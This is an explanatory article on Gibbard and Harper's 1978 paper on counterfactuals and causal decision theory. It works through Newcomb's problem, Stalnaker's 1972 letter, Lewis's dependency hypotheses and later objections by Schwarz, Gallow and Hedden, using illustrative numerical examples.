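# Gibbard and Harper's "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility" (1978)

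## What problem was the paper written to solve, and what did Stalnaker suggest in 1972?

"Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility" is a 1978 paper on rational choice by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. It is one of the first full statements of causal decision theory, the view that a person should choose an act for what it can be expected to bring about. On the rival view, evidential decision theory, the best act is the one that would be the most welcome news. The two views usually recommend the same act, but Gibbard and Harper were concerned with cases where they differ, above all a puzzle about two boxes and a predictor that Robert Nozick had published in 1969. They based their answer on an idea that Robert Stalnaker had sent to his fellow philosopher David Lewis in a 1972 letter.

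### Expected utility, and acts that change the odds

In decision theory, a credence, written P, is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. Theorists assume that credences obey the rules of probability. A utility, written u, measures how much the person wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the usual advice is to pick the act with the highest expected utility. The dispute is over which probability to use as the weight.

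Leonard Savage, the statistician whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave the theory its classic form, used the plain credence in each state of the world:

EU(A) = sum over states S of P(S) × u(A & S)

Savage's formula goes wrong when the act affects the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, and so does not study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing is worth 10 to him, the effort of studying is worth −2, and his credence that he will pass is p. The formula gives 10p − 2 for studying and 10p for not studying, so not studying comes out 2 higher whatever p is. Studying makes passing more likely, but the formula leaves this out because it uses the same p for both acts. Choosing states that the acts cannot affect avoids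 the problem, but the formula gives no way to identify those states.

Richard Jeffrey's repair, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), was to use conditional probabilities. P(S | A) is the credence in S on the supposition that A is true, and it equals P(S & A) divided by P(A):

EU(A) = sum over states S of P(S | A) × u(A & S)

If the student's credence in passing is 0.9 given that he studies and 0.3 given that he does not, studying now scores 9 − 2 = 7 and not studying scores 3. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, says that Jeffrey's theory improves on Savage's because it also covers acts and states that are probabilistically dependent on each other. The theory needs only credences and utilities, and Jeffrey regarded its lack of any notion of cause as a virtue.

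The student's bad argument relied on dominance. One act dominates another when it gives a better result in every possible state of the world, and the principle of dominance is that one should never choose a dominated act. The exam shows that this principle needs some restriction, even though it sounds unanswerable. Nozick's puzzle made it hard to see what the restriction should be.

### Newcomb's problem

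The puzzle came from William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory. Nozick heard it in 1963 from Newcomb's friend Martin Kruskal and published it in 1969. A person faces two boxes. One holds $1,000 and is transparent in most later versions. The other is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already predicted what the person will do. If it predicted that the person would take only the opaque box, it put the million there. If it predicted that the person would take both, or would leave the choice to chance, it left the box empty. The person knows all this.

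| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

In each column the top row is better by $1,000, so taking both boxes dominates. Jeffrey's rule favors taking only the opaque box, because it weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act. The million is almost certainly in the opaque box given that the person takes only that box, and almost certainly not there given that the person takes both. The expected value of taking one box is therefore close to a million dollars, and that of taking both is little more than a thousand.

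People disagree about this. In 1974, Martin Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, over to Nozick, who had gone through the letters readers sent in after an earlier column. Of the first 148 correspondents, 89 would take only the opaque box, 37 would take both, and 22 proposed some form of cheating or objected that the situation was impossible.

Many of the letter writers answered the dominance argument by allowing dominance only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and using Jeffrey's rule everywhere else. This gives the right answer about the exam. In the case of the boxes, it rules out the argument for taking both, since the presence of the million is far from independent of the choice. One could instead describe the states as "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", which may well be independent of the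 choice. But then neither act dominates, because taking both boxes yields $1,000 if the prediction is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, while taking one yields $1 million if it is right and nothing if it is wrong.

Nozick had formulated this restriction in 1969 but rejected it because of cases like the following. A man knows that one of two men is his father but not which. One candidate died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and any child of his will have it too. The gene that causes the disease also produces a tendency towards scholarly life. The other candidate had neither the gene nor the tendency. The son is deciding between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he is going to fall ill. Choosing graduate school, however, would be evidence that he has the gene. So he chooses baseball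 to make it unlikely that he will die young. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since the son's choice of career cannot change who his father is.

The states in this example depend probabilistically on the acts, as they do in the exam, but dominance is plainly the right guide. The two cases differ in influence, because studying helps to bring about a pass, whereas a choice of career only changes what one should believe about one's father. Nozick was cautious about how far this reasoning extended. He explains in Gardner's column that someone who offers a clear case as a parallel to a difficult one must also explain why the difficult one is less clear. He also had not made influence precise, and he had no single formula for expected utility that would give the right answer in both cases.

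### The letter of 21 May 1972

Stalnaker had only just discovered Nozick's essay when he wrote to Lewis. The letter, which Stalnaker published in 1980 as *Letter to David Lewis*, takes up less than two printed pages and contains such a formula. Its ingredient is the counterfactual, a proposition of the form "if I were to do A, S would happen". Stalnaker wrote this as A > S; Gibbard and Harper write A □→ S. Let S₁ to Sₙ be the possible outcomes of an act, exactly one of which will come about. Then

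u(A) = P(A > S₁) × u(S₁) + … + P(A > Sₙ) × u(Sₙ)

The weights are the person's credences in counterfactuals. They can serve as weights because, as the opening sentence of the letter has it, the credences in "if A, then B" for a fixed A and varying B themselves form a probability distribution, so long as A is not absurd. (That depends on Stalnaker's own logic of conditionals, which not everybody accepts.)

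Stalnaker objected to using P(S | A) because someone who deliberates compares what will happen if he does one thing with what would happen if he did another. If P(S | A) differs from P(S), he takes the act to be evidence about S, but he may not think the act influences S. Suppose that an act is a sign of some desirable state S but does nothing to bring it about. Then P(S | A) is higher than P(S), but "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing A. An ostrich here is someone who changes the evidence while knowing that the facts behind it will stay the same, as Nozick's ballplayer does.

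Stalnaker had no doubt that, if there is no backwards causation, the only rational choice in Newcomb's problem is the dominant one, to take both boxes. That had seemed to be a reason to give up maximizing expected utility in such cases. The new weights remove the conflict, because the person's choice makes no difference to a past prediction, and so the principle of expected utility can hold in every case.

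Stalnaker added that a rational person who has taken both boxes should bet that the million is not there, though if the same person had taken only the opaque box, it would have been rational to bet that it was. Conditional probability no longer has a role in choosing acts, but it is still the right way to revise beliefs on new evidence, and one's own choice is evidence about the prediction. Stalnaker thought that a person who now expects only $1,000 has no reason to regret the choice, because a different choice would have changed only the fair betting odds. This will not satisfy defenders of taking one box, but it shows that someone can take both boxes without any hope of having outwitted the predictor.

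### Smoking, with numbers

The formula is most useful when an act is both evidence about a state and an influence on it. An act that is a sign of a state may also help to cause it or work against it, and the evidence and the influence can cancel out. For example, if a medicine helps but mostly the gravely ill take it, those who take it may recover no more often than those who don't. Taking it is then no evidence of recovery, though it is still a good idea.

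Stalnaker's own example is a man deciding whether to smoke. He knows that smoking and cancer are correlated, and he finds two explanations equally likely. The first is that a genetic disposition to cancer tends to accompany a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke, and he has no independent way of finding out whether he has the disposition. The second is that smoking causes cancer. Stalnaker gave no figures beyond the even odds, so the figures that follow are invented.

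In this example, smoking is no evidence for either hypothesis over the other. On the gene hypothesis, cancer has only one cause, a gene that always produces it, and 20% of people but 80% of smokers carry that gene. On the causal hypothesis, smoking causes cancer in 80% of smokers and would cause it in 80% of nonsmokers if they took it up. The man regards himself as an average member of the population.

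| | P(cancer \| smoke) | P(smoke □→ cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| If the gene hypothesis is true | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| If the causal hypothesis is true | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| With credence ½ in each | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The columns differ in the top row. If the gene causes the cancer, 80% of smokers get cancer, but the man would get it only from his genes. His credence that he carries the gene is 0.2, and smoking would not change whether he does. His credence that he would get cancer if he smoked is therefore ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5, while his conditional probability of cancer given smoking is 0.8.

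The advice also depends on the risk of cancer for non-smokers. Suppose a fifth of the population smokes, so that on the gene hypothesis 5% of non-smokers have the gene, and suppose that on the causal hypothesis 5% of non-smokers get cancer anyway. Then P(cancer | not smoke) is 0.05, while P(not smoke □→ cancer) is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.125. Smoking adds 0.75 to the risk when measured by conditional probabilities, but exactly half that, 0.375, when measured by counterfactuals, because only one of the two equally likely hypotheses gives smoking any effect. A man who values smoking at more than 37.5% but less than 75% of the badness of cancer should therefore quit according to Jeffrey's rule but carry on according to Stalnaker's.

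### From the letter to the paper

All this requires that P(A □→ S) and P(S | A) can differ, which was not obvious shortly before the letter. Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, had tied the meaning of conditional statements to conditional probability. According to Edgington (1986), he suggested that a conditional is the proposition whose probability equals the conditional probability. If that had been right, the formula in the letter would have been Jeffrey's formula in another notation.

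Lewis proved that, trivial cases aside, no single reading of "if A, then C" makes its probability equal P(C | A) for all the credences a person might come to have by learning new evidence. He restates the result in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (1986). If some reading did, the conditional would have probability 1 after the person learned C and 0 after they learned not-C, so its probability beforehand would average out to P(C). P(C | A) would then equal P(C), and A could never be evidence for C. The proof allows for two different kinds of expected utility, but it does not show that counterfactuals supply the right weights for a decision.

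Lewis first presented this triviality result in Montreal in 1972, at a meeting of the Canadian Philosophical Association where Stalnaker responded. In the spring of 1975, the University of Western Ontario held a workshop whose proceedings Hooker, Leach and McClennen (1978) edited as *Foundations and Applications of Decision Theory*. Harper brought up Lewis's result and Stalnaker's response at a talk there by Jeffrey, and the game theorist Anatol Rapoport offered to rearrange the schedule to make room for a session on them. Gibbard, then at Pittsburgh, was staying with Harper and learned of the result from him. After a long discussion, they had a draft for a joint presentation. Gibbard completed the draft of the paper that grew out of it, and Harper has since written that Gibbard deserves most of the credit.

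Gibbard and Harper presented a much shorter version in August 1975, at an international congress of logic and philosophy of science in London, Ontario. In January 1976 they circulated a full draft, *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, as a discussion paper of Northwestern University's centre for mathematical economics. The paper was published in 1978 in the first volume of the workshop proceedings. Stalnaker's letter was still unpublished, so his solution became public through Gibbard and Harper, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Gibbard (2013) lists revised versions from 1985 and 1988, as well as a reprint in *Ifs*, the collection that also contains the letter.

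## How does the paper compute expected utility from counterfactuals, and what must it assume?

Gibbard and Harper keep both Jeffrey's way of averaging utilities and Stalnaker's, and they give each its own letter:

V(A) = sum over states S of P(S | A) × u(A & S)

U(A) = sum over states S of P(A □→ S) × u(A & S)

V-utility measures how welcome the news would be that the person is doing A, while U-utility measures how far he can expect A to further his goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both use the same assessment of how desirable each fully specified outcome is, so they differ only in the weights they give those outcomes.

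Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, describes a person deciding whether to see a therapist. Going is evidence of anxiety but does not cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his credence that he has an anxiety disorder is 0.8 given that he goes and 0.3 given that he does not. His credence that he will go is 0.2, so his overall credence in the disorder is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4. Having the disorder has a utility of −10 for him, and a visit would add 2 whether he has it or not.

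| | V-utility | U-utility |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the therapist | 0.8 × (−10) + 2 = −6 | 0.4 × (−10) + 2 = −2 |
| Stay away | 0.3 × (−10) = −3 | 0.4 × (−10) = −4 |

He should stay away if he maximizes V-utility, because going would be bad news about his health. But the visit can't give him the disorder, so his credence in having it is 0.4 in both rows of the U-utility calculation. He should therefore go if he maximizes U-utility, since going is better by the 2 units of good it does.

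### Consequence 1 and Assertion 1

Gibbard and Harper use two principles about counterfactuals. Modus ponens is the rule that if A and A □→ S are both true, S is true. Conditional excluded middle is the principle that either A □→ S or A □→ not-S is true. They derive what they call Consequence 1 from these principles: if A is true, then A □→ S is true exactly when S is true.

To see why, suppose that A is true. If A □→ S is also true, S follows by modus ponens. Now suppose that S is true but A □→ S is false. By conditional excluded middle, A □→ not-S must then be true, and modus ponens gives not-S, which contradicts the supposition. So whenever A and S are both true, A □→ S is true too.

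Consequence 1 connects credences in counterfactuals with conditional probabilities. Provided that P(A) is above zero,

P(A □→ S | A) = P((A □→ S) & A) / P(A), by the definition of conditional probability

= P(S & A) / P(A), because A □→ S and S are true together or false together wherever A is true

= P(S | A), by the definition again.

So P(S | A) is a person's credence in the counterfactual A □→ S on the supposition that he does A. Gibbard and Harper's Assertion 1 follows from this. Doing A is no evidence about what A would lead to if P(A □→ S | A) = P(A □→ S) for every S. In that case P(S | A) = P(A □→ S), so the two formulas have the same weights and U(A) = V(A).

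The condition is about the counterfactuals, and it can hold even when the act is strong evidence about the state. Studying is good evidence that a student will pass. But if his decision to study is no evidence about whether studying would work for him, his credence in "if I studied, I would pass" equals his conditional probability of passing given that he studies. The two kinds of expected utility are then equal for studying, as they are in most everyday decisions.

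Where they disagree, the disagreement comes entirely from the possibility that the person does not do A. The rules of probability and Consequence 1 give

P(A □→ S) = P(A) × P(S | A) + P(not-A) × P(A □→ S | not-A)

For the man and the therapist, this is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4. The second term uses 0.3 because he has the disorder with probability 0.3 if he stays away, and a visit would not have changed that. As he becomes more certain that he will go, the first term makes up more of the sum and U(go) approaches V(go), which matters in the Death in Damascus case.

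### Is there always a fact about what would happen?

Consequence 1 does not need the full strength of conditional excluded middle. On Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, A □→ S is true when S holds in all the A-worlds most similar to the actual world. Fusco notes that on this theory, Consequence 1 requires only that no other world be as similar to the actual world as the actual world is to itself.

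The formula for U needs a further assumption, conditional excluded middle, to ensure that its weights add up to 1. If A is possible, A □→ S and A □→ not-S cannot both be true. Conditional excluded middle adds that they cannot both be false, so the credences in them sum to 1. Without it, the sum may fall short, and Schwarz explains in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* that the act's utility is then skewed towards zero. Someone who cares only about doing A, and values it at 1, should get an expected utility of 1 from A, but gets 0.7 if the weights sum to 0.7. Since the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, moving it could then change which act ranks best.

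Gibbard and Harper themselves had reservations about conditional excluded middle, and a fair coin that nobody tosses shows why. A world in which someone tosses it and it lands heads seems just as similar to the actual world as one in which it lands tails. On Lewis's theory, "if I tossed it, it would land heads" and "if I tossed it, it would land tails" are therefore both false, but conditional excluded middle requires one of them to be true. Lewis thought this was a decisive objection to the principle.

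Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, uses a bet to show what this does to the formula. Someone offers to toss a coin and pay $1 if it lands heads, and the price of the bet is $100. Whoever takes it will lose either $99 or $100. But if "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false in every possible world, a person should give each of them credence zero. The U-utility of the bet is then zero, the same as that of declining, and the theory permits a person to throw away about $100. (Keeping Consequence 1 helps only a little. The counterfactuals are then true or false as usual in the worlds where the person takes the bet, so someone with a credence of 0.01 in taking it would value it at about −$1 when the right figure is −$99.50.)

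Gallow adds that accepting conditional excluded middle as a principle of logic may not be enough. Someone can hold that "either it would land heads or it would land tails" is true, because it is true however the unsettled facts are settled, and still deny that either half is true by itself, in which case the bet would still score zero. The formula needs what Gallow calls counterfactual determinacy, which means that for every act and every possible world, there is one outcome that would result from the act.

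A defender of the formula can accept this and hold that there is a fact about how the coin would land, though nobody can know it. The right credence in each counterfactual is then ½, the bet is worth −$99.50, and the formula gives the correct advice. But whether such facts exist is disputed, and it would be odd if one had to settle that dispute before turning down a bad bet.

### Lewis's repair

In 1981 Lewis published a version of causal decision theory that does not depend on such facts. It uses dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a maximally specific proposition about how the things a person cares about do and do not depend causally on what he does now. The formula is

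U(A) = sum over hypotheses K of P(K) × u(A & K)

The person is uncertain which hypothesis is true, but his act doesn't influence which one is true, so he can use his plain credences as weights, as Savage did. The therapist case has four hypotheses: he has the disorder whatever he does, he is free of it whatever he does, he would have it only if he went, and he would have it only if he stayed away. He gives the first credence 0.4, the second 0.6, and the other two zero, so going is worth 0.4 × (−8) + 0.6 × 2 = −2, as before.

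In chancy cases, Lewis took each hypothesis to specify, for each act, what the objective chances would be if the person did it. The only hypothesis worth considering for the coin is that there would be an even chance of heads if he took the bet. Taking the bet is then worth ½ × (−$99) + ½ × (−$100) = −$99.50. This calculation doesn't require assuming that there is a fact about how the coin would land.

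Gallow lists three assumptions under which Lewis's formula gives the same result as Gibbard and Harper's. Counterfactual determinacy must hold, each outcome must settle everything the person cares about, and each outcome must consist of an act and a state. A dependency hypothesis can then be a list of the outcomes that each act would have. The credence in A □→ O is the total credence of the hypotheses on which A would lead to O, and on each of those hypotheses, doing A has the same value as O. Summing over hypotheses therefore gives the same total as summing over outcomes.

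The two kinds of utility are still linked when the counterfactuals are about chances, as Fusco shows with a proof closely related to the one above.

Lewis had misgivings about assuming that there is always a fact about what the chances would be, since that is a special case of conditional excluded middle. James Joyce later pressed the point by imagining that you had one more child than you ever actually do. He thinks there is no fact about what her chance of becoming a dentist would be.

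Other versions of the theory include causal information in different ways. Brian Skyrms uses the chance of each outcome given the act and the factors outside the person's influence, and averages over full specifications of those factors. Jordan Howard Sobel and Joyce use imaging, which transfers the person's credence in each possible world to the world or worlds that might come about if he did A there.

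### A walk in the rain and a life's work

Even if counterfactuals always have truth values, ordinary counterfactuals may be the wrong ones to use in the formula. Schwarz, in *An argument against some causal decision theories*, imagines someone who would like a walk, but only if it is dry. It is raining heavily, and his credence that he will go is only 1/5. A dry walk is worth 5 to him and a wet walk −5, while staying in is worth 1 in the rain and 0 in dry weather, so he should obviously stay in.

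Now let him describe the states in a roundabout way:

- S₁: it rains, and it is not the case that he walks if and only if he does not actually walk.
- S₂: either it does not rain, or he walks if and only if he does not actually walk.

As a description of how things are, the clause about walking is a contradiction, so S₁ amounts to "it rains" and S₂ to "it does not rain", and he can assign utilities to them on that basis. Inside a counterfactual, however, "actually" still refers to the real world. If he really stays in, then in the imagined situation where he walks, he walks if and only if he does not actually walk. Thus "if I were to walk, S₂ would hold" is true whenever he stays in, and his credence in it is at least 4/5. The U-utility of walking is then at least 4/5 × 5 + 1/5 × (−5) = 3, while that of staying in is at most 1, so he should go out in the downpour.

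The score for walking would fall as he became more inclined to go, but Schwarz points out that this only leaves him indifferent when his probability of going is a little under one half, and indifference is still the wrong attitude.

The obvious reply is that the calculation uses the wrong utility. If he were to walk, S₂ would hold despite the rain. He would have a wet walk, worth −5, but the calculation uses the utility of a dry one. Gibbard and Harper's fully specified outcomes avoid this mistake, because "he walks in the rain" is one of them and has its own utility. I think this answers the case, but the drawback is that anyone who uses the formula must restrict how people may describe the states, even where a person can tell by reflection alone that two descriptions are equivalent.

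Cian Dorr has a case that does not rely on an odd description, which Schwarz retells in the piece on Sobel. Frank has devoted his life to defending the claim that a certain deterministic system of laws, L, is true. L is true, and Frank would hate to have devoted his life to a falsehood. He is considering whether to give $1,000 to charity, which he would like to do but is fairly sure he won't.

If the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together determine what Frank does. If he had done something else, either the past or the laws would have been different. On Lewis's account, we hold the past fixed and suppose a small violation of the actual laws shortly before the act. So if Frank were to give the money, L would be false and his life's work would have been a mistake. His credence in that counterfactual is high, so by the formula he should keep his money, which is absurd.

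Dorr keeps the formula but rejects Lewis's account of counterfactuals. On Dorr's view, if Frank had given the money, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. Schwarz replies that the same problem arises if Frank has instead devoted his life to a highly specific and true hypothesis about the past, although this case is more far-fetched.

Another reply is to count only what the act would cause, together with what is already the case and would remain so. Sobel defined his conditional in this way. Giving to charity would not cause Frank's life's work to be mistaken, so the mistake is not counted. But Schwarz finds this restriction unsatisfactory too. Suppose Tim will believe whatever Frank tells him about L, and Frank wants Tim to believe the truth. By Lewis's standards, if Frank denied L, L would be false, and the denial would cause Tim to have a true belief. The restriction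 does not exclude that supposed benefit. It also removes some of the worlds that would come about if Frank acted, so the weights may no longer add up to 1, which skews the act's utility towards zero.

Gallow thinks that, on a causal reading of the counterfactuals, neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe depend on one's choice. This theory would solve both versions of Frank's problem if it works. Schwarz examines it in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* and is not convinced.

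A simpler option is for Gibbard and Harper to stipulate that their conditional holds fixed whatever the act does not influence. *Two-boxing is irrational* suggests, in connection with a different worry about the conditional, that they can stipulate how to read it and need not rely on ordinary English. This seems reasonable, but one must then already understand influence to apply the formula, which makes it harder to say that counterfactuals explain what influence is.

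### Is it a causal theory?

In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), Hedden argues that philosophers have been wrong to treat the counterfactual theory as a version of causal decision theory. Hedden considers it a better, rival theory, because what an act causes can differ from what would be true if the act were performed.

In one of Hedden's cases, you want a window broken, and somebody else's rock is about to break it. If you throw your own rock, which takes some effort, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window itself. Your throw would cause the result you want, but the window would break whether you threw or not. U-utility correctly recommends saving yourself the effort. Hedden accepts that every existing version of causal decision theory recommends the same, but thinks that these theories thereby abandon the idea of judging acts by how likely they are to cause good results.

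Gallow replies by distinguishing causing an event from influencing whether it happens. Your throw would cause the breaking, and you might have to pay for the window, but you have no influence over whether it breaks. According to Gallow, causal decision theorists have mostly been concerned with influence, even if they sometimes wrote loosely about causes and effects. Gibbard and Harper's own account of consequences fits this reading. Schwarz reports that they counted B as a consequence of A when B would happen if the person did A and would not happen if he did some alternative. By that test the broken window is not a consequence of the throw. (Schwarz objects that the test makes every act a consequence of itself.)

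In another of Hedden's cases, someone enjoys walks for their own sake. A walk does not cause itself, so a theory concerned only with effects might ignore the enjoyment. Gallow points out that Lewis's formula assigns utility to the act and the hypothesis together. Suppose dessert will be cake or jello, with even odds, and the walk cannot affect which. If a walk with cake is worth 4, a walk with jello 2, staying home with cake 2, and staying home with jello 0, then walking scores 3 and staying home scores 1.

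Hedden's remaining objection supposes that you are almost certain the laws are deterministic and must take one of two bets on Q, the proposition that the laws and the initial state of the universe together entail that you take bet A. Bet A wins $1 if Q is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet B wins $10 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. If Q is a state outside your control, B dominates A. But you can't take B if Q is true, so you are certain to lose $1 if you take B and almost certain to win $1 if you take A. Hedden argues that Lewis's theory leads you to take B.

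Gallow answers that Q cannot be a dependency hypothesis, because Lewis required each hypothesis to be compatible with every available act. The theory's recommendation then depends on one's view of counterfactuals. If the past would have been different had you chosen differently, as Dorr holds, then A would win $1 and you should take it. If the laws would have been different, as Lewis held, Gallow thinks that someone who is going to take B would have lost $10 by taking A. A then has the higher expected utility only for someone whose credence that A would win is above 9/11. This result is uncomfortable, but it does not favor Hedden's theory over Lewis's, because the two formulas agree in this case once we settle which counterfactuals are true.

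Gallow concludes that the counterfactual theory is by far the most popular version of causal decision theory, and suggests that Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce preferred the word "causal" partly to leave room for people who analyze influence without counterfactuals. Hedden prefers the formula in Stalnaker's letter and in Gibbard and Harper's paper, and so agrees with them about what to do. But Hedden differs from Lewis and Skyrms about what to do if there is no fact about how an act would turn out. Hedden thinks that in that case there may be no fact about what the chances would be either, and that imaging would be the better repair.

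## Why does the paper recommend taking both boxes?

Before they turn to Newcomb's problem, Gibbard and Harper describe a case with no predictor in it. King Solomon wants to send for Bathsheba, another man's wife. Kings who lack charisma often do this sort of thing, and they often lose their thrones to revolts. Charismatic kings rarely do it and rarely face revolts. Sending for Bathsheba would not itself cause a revolt, but it would be a sign that Solomon lacks charisma, and lack of charisma is what brings revolts about. (In the Bible it is Solomon's father, David, who sends for Bathsheba.)

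Suppose, with invented numbers, that a revolt has a utility of −100 for Solomon and having Bathsheba adds 10. Six in ten uncharismatic kings face a revolt, compared with one in ten charismatic kings. Solomon's credence that he lacks charisma is 0.9 given that he sends for her and 0.4 given that he abstains. His credence that he will send for her is 0.2, so his overall credence that he lacks charisma is 0.5.

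| | P(revolt \| act) | V-utility | P(act □→ revolt) | U-utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send for Bathsheba | 0.55 | −45 | 0.35 | −25 |
| Abstain | 0.30 | −30 | 0.35 | −35 |

If Solomon maximizes V-utility, he doesn't send for the woman he wants, in order to avoid bad news about his own character. If he maximizes U-utility, he sends for her.

Evidential decision theorists have a way to avoid the first result. In the forum post *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?*, AlexMennen argues that Solomon's desire for Bathsheba, which he already knows about, is itself the evidence about his charisma. Once Solomon has taken that desire into account, he learns nothing more about his charisma by sending for her, so sending also has the higher V-utility. This reply, known as the tickle defense, works only if the desire provides all the evidence. A commenter on the post pointed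 out that charismatic kings might feel the same temptation and then find a reason to resist it. In that case, the choice is still evidence, even for a king who knows what he wants.

### Dominance and causal independence

Sending for Bathsheba is better by 10 whether or not there is a revolt, so it dominates abstaining. The student who decided not to study also relied on dominance. Gibbard and Harper therefore need a condition that allows Solomon's argument and excludes the student's.

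Gibbard and Harper define a state S as causally independent of the choice between A and B when A □→ S and B □→ S are either both true or both false. In other words, choosing one act rather than the other would make no difference to whether S holds. Revolt meets this condition in Solomon's case, but passing the exam does not in the student's.

Now suppose that a person is certain that each of the states S₁ to Sₙ is causally independent of the choice between A and B. For each state Sᵢ, his credence in A □→ Sᵢ then equals his credence in B □→ Sᵢ. Call this shared credence pᵢ. Subtracting one U-utility from the other gives

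U(A) − U(B) = sum over i of pᵢ × [u(A & Sᵢ) − u(B & Sᵢ)]

If A dominates B, every bracket is positive. The weights are never negative, and by conditional excluded middle they add up to 1, so at least one is above zero. The sum is therefore positive, and A has the higher U-utility.

If A and B are the only options, pᵢ is the person's credence in Sᵢ. He will do one of the two acts, and by Consequence 1 the counterfactual about that act is true exactly when Sᵢ is true. The counterfactual about the other act has the same truth value, so the same holds for it. The formula for U then becomes Savage's formula, with a test for which states one may use.

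Many of Gardner's letter writers favored probabilistic independence as the condition for using dominance, but this condition is too strict in some cases and too lax in others. It would forbid Solomon to use dominance because revolt is more probable given that he sends for Bathsheba than given that he abstains, even though he has no influence over whether there is a revolt.

The condition can also lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose that the medicine from the earlier example, which helps but is taken mostly by the gravely ill, tastes foul, and that 60% of patients who take it recover, as do 60% of those who don't. Recovery is then probabilistically independent of taking the medicine. A patient who skips it avoids the taste whether or not he recovers, so the condition allows him to skip it on grounds of dominance, even though skipping it lowers his chance of recovery.

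Causal decision theorists still use causal independence to restrict principles of this kind. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* discusses a version that applies when two acts are equally rational supposing some event does not happen. If the event is causally independent of the choice, how the acts compare overall should depend only on how they compare supposing it does happen. Orthodox causal decision theory satisfies this principle.

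### The calculation for the boxes

Let the predictor in Newcomb's problem be right 90% of the time, whichever choice the person makes, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. The V-utilities are

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

For the U-utilities, Gibbard and Harper argue that the million is already in the opaque box or already absent, so its presence is causally independent of the choice. The person's credence that it is there, m, is then the right weight for both acts:

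U(one box) = m × 1,000,000 + (1 − m) × 0 = 1,000,000m

U(both boxes) = m × 1,001,000 + (1 − m) × 1,000 = 1,000,000m + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the value of m, the probability that the opaque box contains $1,000,000. The value of m depends on what the person expects to do. If he thinks he is equally likely to take one box or both, m is 0.5, so taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If he is almost certain that he will take both, m is close to 0.1, and the values are about $100,000 and $101,000.

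V-utility can favor taking one box even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. According to Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), it does so when the probability of the million given one box is more than 0.001 higher than its probability given both. A predictor who is equally accurate about both choices meets this condition if they are right more than 50.05% of the time.

The predictor's accuracy has no effect on the difference between the U-utilities, and Gibbard and Harper recommend taking both boxes even if the predictor is infallible. *Two-boxing is irrational* explains that by this they mean the predictor is in fact always right, not that it would have been right whatever the person had done. If someone takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty, then on their view he would have got nothing by taking only that box, and the prediction, which was in fact correct, would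 have been wrong.

Many people would take both boxes if the predictor is usually right, but only one if the predictor is certain to be right. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that switching is irrational and comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. If so, certainty about the prediction is no reason to change one's choice, but this does not settle which choice is right.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

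People who take only the opaque box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. One-boxers ask how a choice that leaves people poorer can be rational. Gibbard and Harper answer, in a passage that Lewis quotes, that if a good predictor "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". Most people who took both boxes could not have got the million, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose.

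Lewis agreed with this but did not think it should persuade one-boxers, and he called the result a standoff. He imagined a predictor that announces it will leave the million only for people it expects to make the choice with the lower V-utility. If that choice were taking one box, taking one box would be strong evidence of the million, and so would have the higher V-utility. The same goes for taking both. If the two choices were tied, the predictor would never leave the million, and taking both would be better by $1,000, so they would not be tied. The story is therefore impossible. One-boxers cannot expect, at the moment of choosing, that the choice they consider irrational will be the one that pays, so they need not accept that for every theory of rationality, a predictor could reward the choices it considers irrational.

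Evidential decision theorists also face a problem when both boxes are transparent, a version that Gibbard and Harper discuss. Someone who can see the contents learns nothing more about them from his choice, so taking both has the higher V-utility by $1,000. A good predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. The million goes to people who would leave the thousand behind even after seeing the million. Lewis's argument does not rule this out, because the person has already seen the contents when he chooses.

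A dialogue in *Riches and Rationality* contains a possible defense. Erica saw an empty box and Fred saw a million, so Erica says they faced different choices and Fred's wealth doesn't show that she was irrational. But she thinks she and Chloe faced the same choice, with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires, so Chloe's smaller winnings show that Chloe was irrational. Chloe replies that she was unlucky and could have had $1,001,000. Gibbard and Harper would add that people with the same evidence may still have had different amounts of money in front of them. Even though nobody could see that difference, it matters if the question is what someone could have got.

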